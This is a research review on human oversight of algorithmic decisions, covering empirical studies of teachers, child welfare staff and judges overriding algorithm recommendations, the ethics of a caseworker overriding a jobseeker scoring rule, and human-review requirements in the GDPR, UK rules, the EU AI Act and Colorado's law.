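When the proposed mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points if teachers thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.58 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of 0.3 points in either direction.

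Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to how able and responsible the AI seemed to teachers. This explanation is less certain than the main result, because teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, and on average they rated a colleague as more able than the AI even when the mark was harsh.

The experiment did not vary the student's race or gender, so it can't show whether teachers discriminate, but it does suggest how much of an AI's bias might remain after they review its marks. Suppose an AI marks 20 percent of girls' work and 10 percent of boys' work three points too low. Without review, girls lose an average of 0.3 points more than boys. If teachers correct harsh marks as they did in the experiment, regardless of the student's gender, they remove nearly half of this gap, leaving about 0.16 points. If they thought the same marks came from a colleague, the remaining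 gap would be about 0.14 points.

Real teachers might correct less than this. The list of right and wrong answers made the fair mark easy to work out, and teachers marking real essays have no such list.

### Child welfare workers and a smaller racial gap

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, whose staff had been good at spotting scores that were too low. They compared the staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score (15 or more out of 20). They excluded cases that the law or the agency's rules decided automatically.

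The paper reported that staff had reduced the gap in investigation rates between Black and white children from 20 percentage points to 9. After the county sent the researchers corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
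|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the algorithm | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Algorithm alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The size of the gap depends partly on how many children the county would investigate under the algorithm, but a stricter cutoff would not have closed it. If the county had investigated only the children whose scores made an investigation mandatory, the rates would have been 32.5 percent for Black children and 20.8 percent for white children.

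The staff therefore kept most of the algorithm's disparity out of their decisions, but they treated Black and white children about as differently as they had before they had the algorithm. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found that workers in Douglas County, Colorado, also relied on their own judgment. In transcripts of discussions about 207 reports, some of which came with a score, they found only two cases where workers changed their decision because of a high score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but explained away those they disagreed with, often because they thought the algorithm put too much weight on a family's past.

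Reviewers could reduce a racial gap without thinking about race. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the researchers, describes an Allegheny worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant. If old convictions raise the scores of more Black families than white families, ignoring them will narrow the gap.

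But careless overrides would narrow it too. Suppose staff reverse a share *a* of the recommendations to investigate and a share *b* of the recommendations not to, at the same rates for both groups. The gap then becomes

final gap = (1 − *a* − *b*) × algorithm's gap.

If staff had reversed 37 percent of the recommendations to investigate and 23 percent of the others at random, they would have investigated about 50 percent of Black children and 43 percent of white children, which is what happened. They surely didn't choose at random, but the smaller racial gap doesn't by itself show that they were correcting the algorithm's mistakes.

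Accuracy could help distinguish between these explanations, but the result reversed when the analysis was corrected. The original analysis found the algorithm alone 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, and the corrected one found it 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is better. They also used recalculated scores, which correct a technical fault in the scores staff saw, so some apparent overrides may have been decisions to follow a faulty score. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some difference in investigation rates could be justified if children in one group really are at greater risk.

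*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial, gives better evidence on whether children benefited, because it used hospital records. Teams of child welfare workers in another American county could see a risk score for some families but not others. Access to the score reduced an index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations, although the overall rate of investigations did not change.

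Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average risk than another child with a similar risk. The rates were comparable when teams had the score. Grimon and Mills also calculated that if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, Hispanic and low-income children would have faced significantly more investigations than they did when workers decided without the score. Gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and income were smaller when workers used the score than they would have been under this rule, though some of the differences are imprecise.

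This is the most encouraging evidence that people and an algorithm can reduce each other's disparities, but the racial result is based on only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. Gaps in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children also fell by 50 to 80 percent, but these reductions are not statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result here because of a software error.

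### One recommendation, used unevenly

Judges in Kentucky seem to have widened a racial gap by overriding the 2011 law's recommendation against money bail. An earlier study by Albright, summarised by Cheng and colleagues, found that judges' decisions became more racially unequal than before, and more unequal than the recommendations alone.

Part of the reason, Albright found, was that judges in counties with more white residents changed their decisions more than judges in counties with more Black residents. This can widen the statewide gap between Black and white defendants even if every judge treats them alike.

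Suppose two counties each have 100 defendants who qualify for the recommendation. The first has 80 white and 20 Black defendants, and the second has 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Before the law, both judges release 30 percent of each group without money bail. Afterwards, the first judge releases 60 percent of each group and the second releases 40 percent.

| | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap |
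|---|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0 points |
| After the law | 56 of 100 | 44 of 100 | 12 points |

The gap arises in the same way as the one between offices North and South, but here both groups are better off than before. Someone who mainly wants fewer Black defendants to face money bail would welcome the change, but it would be a new problem for someone who mainly wants equal treatment. The state could close the gap by persuading the second judge to use the recommendation as often as the first does. The gap would also close if the first judge became stricter, but nobody would benefit.

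Albright also found that individual judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants, so differences between counties explain only part of the racial gap. A court that wants to reduce the gap needs to know how much comes from each cause, because training judges to treat similar defendants alike would not change the differences between counties.

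### When review narrows or widens a gap

Whether review narrows a gap between groups depends on which recommendations reviewers override, and for whom. Suppose an AI recommends interviews for 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and reviewers reject 10 percent of the people it recommends. The table shows what happens if reviewers also approve some of the people the AI rejects.

| Share of rejected applicants rescued | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Gap | Decisions overridden |
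|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of men, 10% of women | 50 | 42 | 8 points | 10% |
| 10% of men, 20% of women | 50 | 48 | 2 points | 13% |
| 20% of men, 10% of women | 55 | 42 | 13 points | 12.5% |

In the last two rows, the override rates are almost the same, but the AI's original 10-point gap narrows in one and widens in the other. Reviewers who override both groups at the same rates narrow the gap a little, as in the Allegheny calculation. They widen it only by favouring the group that the AI already favours. Virginia's judges may have done something similar when they gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same risk score.

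If an algorithm's recommendations don't differ between groups, there is no gap for reviewers to narrow, and they will create one if they treat the groups differently. Review is therefore most likely to reduce discrimination when the algorithm is more biased than the reviewers, and to add it when the algorithm is less biased. The same reviewers could do both, since an algorithm may be less biased than they are about gender but more biased about nationality.

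Reviewers are also more likely to correct a bias if they can see what causes it. The Allegheny worker could see an old conviction and decide it didn't matter. The Washington participants saw only a list of recommended candidates, with no explanation for the AI's choices. As the European experiment showed, knowing that an AI may discriminate is not enough, because reviewers can't tell from a general warning which recommendations to change.

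Working in a group may help too. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the score improved equity more when larger teams used it. But the county did not assign workers to teams at random, so the larger teams may have differed in other ways.

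## Whether an override against the designer's goal can be right

The recruiters and bank staff interviewed after the European discrimination experiment put their employers' interests ahead of their own views of fairness. Whether that was right depends on what a reviewer owes the designer.

Suppose an employment agency can pay for 100 welding courses a year. It reserves them for jobseekers with a medium chance of finding work, because the course raises their chances by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 5 points for people with a low chance. Martin is 57, spent eight years caring for his mother and is scored as having a low chance, so the rule excludes him. His caseworker books him a place anyway, and someone with a medium chance goes without. Going by the averages, about one fewer person finds work for every seven overrides like this.

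The caseworker might have one of several reasons. Martin may have shown her a letter from a workshop that will hire him once he has the certificate. She may think it is wrong to deny expensive help to the people with the worst prospects. Or Martin may simply remind her of her father, who lost his job at the same age.

### The case for following the rule

Tschiatschek and colleagues hold that only the designer should have the power to set long-term goals. In a democracy, the usual reason is accountability, since voters can remove a government whose training policy they dislike but can't remove a caseworker. If she changes who gets the courses, she changes the policy without anyone's consent. Harvard Kennedy School's *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI* (2024) counts it as an abuse of discretion when public employees resist a policy goal just because they disagree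 with it.

The other main argument is that an agency should treat like cases alike. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell, 2021) lists inconsistent decisions and departures from policy by low-level officials among the endemic problems that AI could in theory help agencies solve.

The inconsistency can be large. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues studied about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas (*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, 2026). In similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76 percent of the time, but different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. The cases were matched only on recorded facts, so unrecorded facts may have justified some of the disagreement. But unrecorded facts would also lead magistrates to depart from their own earlier rulings, so the extra disagreement between magistrates probably came from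 differences between the magistrates themselves.

The argument from accountability is weaker when the designer has a weak mandate. A private lender can expect its staff to pursue its goals because they agreed to do a job, but no voter endorsed those goals. A public agency's mandate can also be weak. Austria's data protection authority banned the employment service's jobseeker score partly because it found no law authorising the score. If officials at head office chose the cutoff that excludes Martin, both the rule and the override came from unelected staff. Vredenburgh (2023), in *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, argues that people governed by bureaucratic rules need more democracy inside bureaucracies to be self-governing, but that this conflicts with the reasons for having bureaucracies. Head office still has an advantage over the caseworker, because its rule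 applies to everyone and legislators can question a minister about it.

Binns (2019) points out in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that consistency also depends on a prior judgement about which similarities matter. If two applicants have the same exam score but one took the exam in a second language, that applicant may well be more able. Someone who thinks language matters will not consider the two cases alike. Similarly, Martin may have the same score as a man who spent eight years turning down jobs, and people will disagree about whether the agency should treat them alike.

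### The case for discretion

A person might also have a right to be judged on their own circumstances, whatever usually happens to similar people. Binns calls this individual justice and traces it to Aristotle's remark that some matters can't be judged rightly in general terms. German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. An algorithm can't provide individual justice, however detailed its data, because everyone with the same recorded features gets the same result. A human reviewer might provide it by considering mitigating circumstances and facts outside the file. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that the growing use of predictive algorithms in court is incompatible with the law's commitment to this kind of justice.

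Taken strictly, though, individual justice would rule out most human decisions as well, since it requires the decision-maker to disregard evidence from similar earlier cases. A caseworker who trusts Martin's letter relies on her experience that employers who write such letters usually keep their word. She is generalising too, but from a fact that the algorithm lacked. More realistically, the agency owes Martin a hearing with someone who will listen to what is unusual about his case and can act on it, though this would not entitle him to the course.

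The magistrates in Harris County show why such a hearing can matter. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues looked for rulings that no good simple model of that magistrate's decisions could reproduce. These made up 2 to 33 percent of a magistrate's cases. The researchers checked a sample by hand, and every ruling in it involved an error in the records, charges in another county that the data left out, or details of the case that the magistrate had mentioned. None looked arbitrary, although a magistrate can mention a detail to justify a decision made for other reasons.

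A second defence of discretion is that the designer's goal may be unjust. Binns explains that luck egalitarians think people should not be worse off because of circumstances they did not choose. Martin's age, 57, is one such circumstance. He did in a sense choose to look after his mother, but some philosophers reply that people who give up a career to help others shouldn't end up much worse off for it. Either view counts against a rule that denies him help because his chances are poor. The agency could answer that its rule gets more people into work, many of whom have had bad luck too. Democracies have elections and legislatures partly to settle reasonable disagreements about values like this one.

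An agency may also benefit from employing people who see these questions differently. Vredenburgh, in *AI and bureaucratic discretion* (2023), compares AI systems in public administration to front-line officials, often indifferent ones, and warns that these systems can make an agency's moral outlook too uniform. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that a bureaucracy must both carry out legislation legitimately and act as a steward that helps maintain and improve society, and that it needs officials with moral agency for both. But officials' outlooks can also go wrong, and Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, describes three "pathologies" of front-line work, which he calls the indifferent, the enforcer and the caregiver. An agency that relies on varied personalities has to accept that Martin's prospects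 will depend partly on which official he sees.

### Officials who make policy whether they mean to or not

Both arguments assume that the caseworker can choose between applying the policy and judging the individual. Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) gives reasons to doubt that front-line officials can fully do either. Lipsky studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public, and argued that their decisions, routines and ways of coping with pressure in effect become public policy. For example, welfare offices may reduce the number of people who seek help even though their staff seldom tell anyone not to apply.

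Agencies' goals are often ambiguous, so even an obedient caseworker has to interpret them. If the rule reserved courses for people "likely to benefit", she would have to decide how likely a person had to be. But large caseloads stop her from giving each person individual attention. Lipsky found that officials instead develop routines for processing people in bulk. At best these are fair, and at worst they turn into favouritism and stereotyping. A jobseeker who sees a caseworker therefore doesn't necessarily get individual consideration.

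Lipsky describes where policy gets made, but his account does not establish that caseworkers have a right to make it. He explicitly declines to excuse the failings of front-line agencies.

### Why the caseworker's reason matters

Departing from the rule, departing from the agency's goal and doing wrong are three different things. The table applies these distinctions to Martin's case. It also adds a caseworker who refuses him the course after noticing that his score is low only because of a mistake in his file.

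| What the caseworker does | Breaks the rule? | Sets back the agency's goal? | Acts wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funds Martin because of the letter | Yes | No | No |
| Funds Martin because she objects to the rule | Yes | Yes | Depends on the rule and her alternatives |
| Funds Martin because he reminds her of her father | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refuses Martin despite the mistake in his file | No | Yes | Yes |

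Suppose that, given the letter, the course would raise Martin's chance of work from 15 to 85 percent. That 70-point gain is far larger than the 20 points the other jobseeker would have gained from the place. The agency wrote its rule to get people into work, so someone who believes caseworkers should be faithful to the designer's goal should approve of the override. The caseworker should also be willing to do the same for anyone with such a letter, and should record her reason. The agency could then start asking every jobseeker about conditional job offers, which would help people whose caseworkers are less flexible.

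If the caseworker objects to the rule, she books the course even though she knows that Martin would gain only about 5 points. She has clearly departed from the agency's goal, as Virginia's judges did when they were lenient towards young defendants. It is harder to say whether she has done wrong. Suppose one caseworker in five shares her objection and acts on it. About a fifth of low scorers would then get a course, depending on which caseworker they saw, which is neither the agency's policy nor the one she believes in. If the rule is merely a debatable way to share out scarce places, she has good reason to follow it and argue for a change. But if it excluded people because of their religion, it would be better for a fifth of them to escape it than for none to, even though they would be treated inconsistently.

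Many real rules fall between these extremes. In *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, Vredenburgh argues that officials should have more latitude than the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli would allow. The law may also partly support an objector, as it would have supported an Austrian adviser who booked an expensive course for a low-group client. Resigning in protest might not help people like Martin, because, as Lipsky notes, it could leave them with officials who care less.

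In any case, she should openly write down her objection so that her managers can overrule her or reconsider the rule. If she pretends there was a letter, she hides the disagreement and gives the agency false information about what helps people find work.

An override out of sympathy can be expected to set the agency back as much as one based on a moral objection, but it is harder to defend. The caseworker could not justify it to the person who lost the place, or to the next 57-year-old, who doesn't look like her father. German and Italian reviewers in the European experiment showed a similar partiality in favouring applicants from their own country. Sympathy can still be useful if it leads her to ask more questions and she finds out about the letter, which would then justify the override. But she would be treating other clients unfairly if she never asked them the same questions.

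None of these judgements depends on how things turn out. Even if the workshop closed before Martin finished the course, the caseworker would still have been right to trust the letter.

### Who answers for the result

If Martin stays unemployed after his course, a manager may ask the caseworker why she broke the rule, though probably nobody would have asked her to explain if she had followed it and he had stayed unemployed.

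Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automated systems often take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and misleading readings led the operators to shut off the emergency pumps. Headlines blamed human error. After Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, news reports also focused on the pilots' confusion. The autopilot had handed over control when ice blocked the speed sensors, a problem the manufacturer already knew about and had begun to fix on other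 aircraft.

Elish accepts that the operators and pilots made serious mistakes, but objects that they got more of the blame than their share of control justified. In her counterexample, a 1980s radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The machine's operators could not have seen the fault, and investigators had months to find it before the story became public. Elish expects misplaced blame to be more likely after sudden, highly publicised accidents.

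Schmitz and Bryson reject the related claim that bringing AI into a bureaucracy necessarily creates "ethics sinks" where responsibility disappears. They treat AI as part of an institution's structure, like its rules and procedures, and argue that a carefully designed system can support officials' moral agency. This is compatible with Elish's examples, which show what can happen when the design is poor.

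A caseworker has more control than a pilot with minutes to react. She can call the workshop, so she is responsible for checking the letter. But the agency decides what the file contains, what the rule is and how many clients she sees. If it allows ten minutes for an interview and the letter is never mentioned, the agency bears most of the responsibility.

Blame can also discourage good overrides. The operators at Three Mile Island had overridden an automatic safety system, which made their part in the accident easy to see. Doing nothing doesn't always protect people from blame, either. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software misidentified the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking was off, and attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had failed to brake. In an employment office, the harm from following a bad recommendation is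 much harder to see. A caseworker who fears blame may therefore, like the judge in the bail example, go along with the recommendation despite a convincing letter. An agency that wants her to use such information has to accept that some reasonable overrides will turn out badly.

### Choosing a human at some cost in accuracy

Some people think that a human should decide even when an algorithm would make fewer mistakes. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes such a right emerging in European and American law, and notes that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. One argument for it is that a human official can give reasons and answer for them. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* calls accountable, reason-giving discretion a core commitment of democratic government, and warns that replacing civil servants with AI could undermine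 it.

Suppose an algorithm alone would misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants, and caseworkers who make the final decisions misjudge 120. Keeping the caseworkers means 20 more wrong decisions, but all 1,000 applicants can put their case to someone who can change the result. That might be acceptable when the decision is about a welding course, but it would be much harder to defend if the 20 extra errors were missed cancers.

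Accepting extra errors in exchange for a caseworker's review makes sense only if applicants benefit from that review. The caseworker needs time to listen, access to facts outside the file, authority to change the decision and enough understanding to explain it. If she approves each recommendation after thirty seconds, applicants get nothing in return for the extra errors. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight also depends on reviewers' relationships with colleagues, the system's developers and the people affected, and that confident-looking AI outputs may discourage professionals from asking one another for advice. A colleague might know, for example, whether the workshop has kept its promises before.

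An agency could keep more of the algorithm's accuracy by letting it decide most cases and offering a human decision to anyone who asks. Manchanda and colleagues stress the need for this kind of recourse when the data are wrong or the circumstances unusual. With fewer cases, caseworkers could spend longer on each one. But Martin would have to know that his letter mattered and be willing to insist on it. Lipsky writes that clients who demand their rights risk antagonising the officials they depend on, and that this dilemma is most severe for people who are poor or belong to a minority. So the people who most need a human decision may be among the least likely to ask for one.

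## What laws requiring human review assume

Data protection and AI laws in Europe and parts of the United States now entitle people to a human decision in some cases, or restrict decisions that nobody has reviewed. They specify, in varying detail, what a reviewer must know and be free to do. But none of the four main laws discussed here requires an organisation to show that its reviewers improve decisions.

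### What four laws ask of a reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

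The article sets no requirements for the human reviewer, so a literal reading would let an employer avoid the restriction by having someone click "accept" on every recommendation. European data protection authorities therefore issued guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Austria's supreme administrative court applied the same reasoning to AMAS.

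The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. The new rules treat a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". They allow such decisions in more circumstances than before, if people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The legislation doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires organisations to consider how far a decision rests on profiling. Ministers can also issue regulations that settle particular cases.

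Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending and public benefits, so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU lawmakers have postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

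Colorado has the most demanding test of whether a review was real. A state law signed in May 2026 covers software used to "materially influence" decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other important matters. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the detailed rules that the Attorney General adopted in November 2026. If an employer looks at an applicant's score before or while deciding, the rules presume that the score materially influenced the decision.

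To rebut this presumption, the employer needs evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence of a decision inconsistent with the software's output also helps. In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The manager can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of that work, but could not do so after simply hiring the top name on a ranked list.

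If the law covers the software, a rejected applicant must get an explanation of its role within 30 days and can ask for a human review. The employer must then finish the review within 45 days without using AI. Staney notes that the rules are not yet final and that a court order has suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Crenshaw (2026) objected to an earlier draft on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, arguing in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state should narrow the presumption to match the statute.

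The table shows what each law requires of the reviewer, and whether it also requires better decisions.

| | Person present | Competent | Informed | Able to disagree | Better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, with exceptions | In guidance | In guidance | In guidance | No |
| UK rules | "Meaningful" involvement, or intervention on request | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | No |
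| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colorado | To rebut the presumption, or on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The AI Act comes closest to a requirement about outcomes, because Article 14 defines the aim of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. But the Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether the reviewer improves decisions.

### How a review can remove legal protection

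Under the GDPR, the UK rules and the Colorado law, a reviewer's involvement helps determine whether people get the law's protections. California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, are similar. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, they cover software only if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

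Suppose two Colorado employers each reject an applicant after seeing the same low score. One recruiter accepts the score after ten seconds, while the other spends half an hour on the application. The first applicant is entitled to an explanation and a human review, but the second may not be, because the employer can argue that the score didn't materially influence the decision. This makes sense if the law is meant to give applicants that half hour of attention. But if the score swayed the second recruiter without her noticing, the second applicant has lost a way to find out.

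The employer is also in the odd position of arguing that a score it paid for made no real difference. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, finds a similar contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision. The court let judges use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score has to change some sentences to improve sentencing, so one that can't change any is useless.

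### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 documents about government algorithms, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and manuals for risk scores. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human input. He concludes that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them.

The documents that call for meaningful input suggest that a reviewer should be able to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. According to Green, these conditions either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to meet. In most studies he reviews, people who can override an algorithm tend to make its decisions worse. Explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong. Automation bias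 persists after training and explicit instructions to check the output, so a reviewer could remain aware of the bias, as the AI Act requires, and still not resist it. In simulated bail and sentencing cases, risk scores also led people, without realising it, to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

Some of the guidance Green reviews warns that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions should count as solely automated. Colorado's rules similarly treat a decision against the software's output as evidence of a real review. Both could encourage bad overrides. Suppose an algorithm makes the right yes-or-no decision in 950 of 1,000 cases. A perfect reviewer would override it 50 times. If a regulator expected 150 overrides, at least 100 of them would be mistakes, and at most 900 decisions would be right. Neither the guidance nor Colorado's rules set such a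 quota, but an employer that needs to show its reviewers are independent has a reason to welcome even wrong overrides. The hiring managers and bail judges discussed earlier show that frequent overrides are not a sign of good judgement.

Green's second objection is that these policies legitimise flawed tools. The Wisconsin court had doubts about COMPAS's accuracy and about defendants' rights to a fair process, but judges' discretion gave it a reason to allow the score anyway. The Austrian employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns.

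Oversight policies can also shift blame from an agency's leaders to its reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed a sloppy investigation, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

The evidence for Green's first objection doesn't all support the same remedy. If overrides make an algorithm's decisions worse, that is a reason to follow the algorithm more closely, but it doesn't show that an agency would do better without the algorithm. Green also counts the Virginia judges' overrides as harmful, although many probably came from the judges' views about young defendants rather than an inability to judge the score. Training would do little to reduce such overrides, and whether they were harmful depends on whose goals are the standard.

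### Making an agency prove its case first

Green wants algorithms to be supervised. He proposes requiring an agency to justify both the algorithm and the planned oversight before using either.

The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the tool is. Green puts police facial recognition in this category and would ban it. For other uses, it would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has done well in rigorous, public tests, the algorithm can mostly decide alone, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

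An agency that wants to combine people and an algorithm would then have to test the combination. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the tool is in use. The agency would publish its justification and would need approval from the public or a democratically accountable body before going ahead. One model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. None of the policies Green surveyed required an agency to test people and an algorithm together before using them.

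For AMAS, this would have meant showing that the score improved advisers' decisions and that letting advisers change the score was useful. AMS offices counted how often advisers changed scores, but that count could not have shown either.

Such tests can require many cases. A randomised trial would need about 3,400 released defendants in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in misconduct of 2.4 percentage points, the gap between the mid-Atlantic bail judges and their algorithm, at the usual 5 percent significance level. The Wisconsin analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues had 1,891 cases in total. Laboratory experiments can be smaller because researchers can choose cases where they know the right answer, but participants may behave differently when nobody's liberty is at stake. Their behaviour may also change over time, as the behaviour of Virginia's judges did.

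Green's proposal also puts the burden of proof on the new tool rather than on existing practice. If officials are deciding badly on their own, people will keep suffering from those decisions while the agency gathers evidence. In their child welfare trial, Grimon and Mills could find the benefits of a risk score only because a county let its workers use the score on real cases. A law based on Green's proposal would need to allow trials like that one before full approval.

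### What a right to review can achieve

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it protects people from bad decisions. A review can also let someone challenge a decision and require an official to answer for it, even if decisions don't improve on average. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on Colorado's rules, Kerry Thornhill argues that this requires more than an invitation to appeal. People must be able to identify the grounds for a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them.

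Zweifel-Keegan explains that under Colorado's law, a rejected applicant can have a factual error corrected, such as a wrong employment date, but can't demand a correction to a score or prediction. An applicant who thinks the facts are right but the score is unfair therefore has to rely on the human review.

Green doubts that human intervention after a decision would improve it, because people are bad at judging algorithms' outputs. But in an appeal, the reviewer also hears from the applicant, who may supply private information and has a strong incentive to point out a mistake. Experiments in which reviewers see only a file and a recommendation can't show how well such a review would work.

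His other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a right to ask for review helps only people who know about it and can use it, and they may already have been harmed by then. Suppose an employer wrongly rejects 60 people, and 5 percent of rejected applicants ask for a review. Unless people with good grounds are more likely to ask, even a perfect reviewer will correct only 3 of the 60 mistakes. The right can matter a great deal to those three people, but the employer can't rely on these requests to find out how often its system is wrong.

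Reviewers sometimes catch errors without an appeal. Green acknowledges the study of Allegheny County's hotline staff, who resisted many wrongly computed scores, and contrasts it with evidence that an algorithm's errors can make experts' judgements worse. Both results are possible because reviewers work under different conditions. The hotline staff could check the original records, which many reviewers don't have.

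### Conditions that a law could require

If reviewers succeed under some conditions and fail under others, lawmakers could require the conditions under which they succeed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published advice on this in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Unlike the four laws, the advice counts oversight as effective only if it tangibly improves outcomes. It takes four necessary conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024). Reviewers need a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate a decision, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", which means a commitment to reducing risks for everyone affected.

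Formal authority alone doesn't give a reviewer this freedom. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm in Poland's employment service sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different support. Advisers could change a person's group, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. A law that required only that advisers have the power to disagree would not have addressed these obstacles.

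The EDPS recommends giving reviewers enough time, protecting them from reprisals when they override a recommendation, training them on examples of the system's failures, and having outsiders audit how the reviewers work. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95 percent of the time. That rate is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove that the police were careless.

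Planting errors would be more informative. The EDPS describes airport software that inserts images of fictional threats into luggage X-rays at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. An employment agency could similarly plant 200 wrong recommendations among its advisers' cases. If advisers caught 120, the agency would know they catch about 60 percent of errors like these, without waiting years to see who finds work. It would also need to count how often they reject correct recommendations, and make sure no planted error affected a real jobseeker. The test would still provide little information about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

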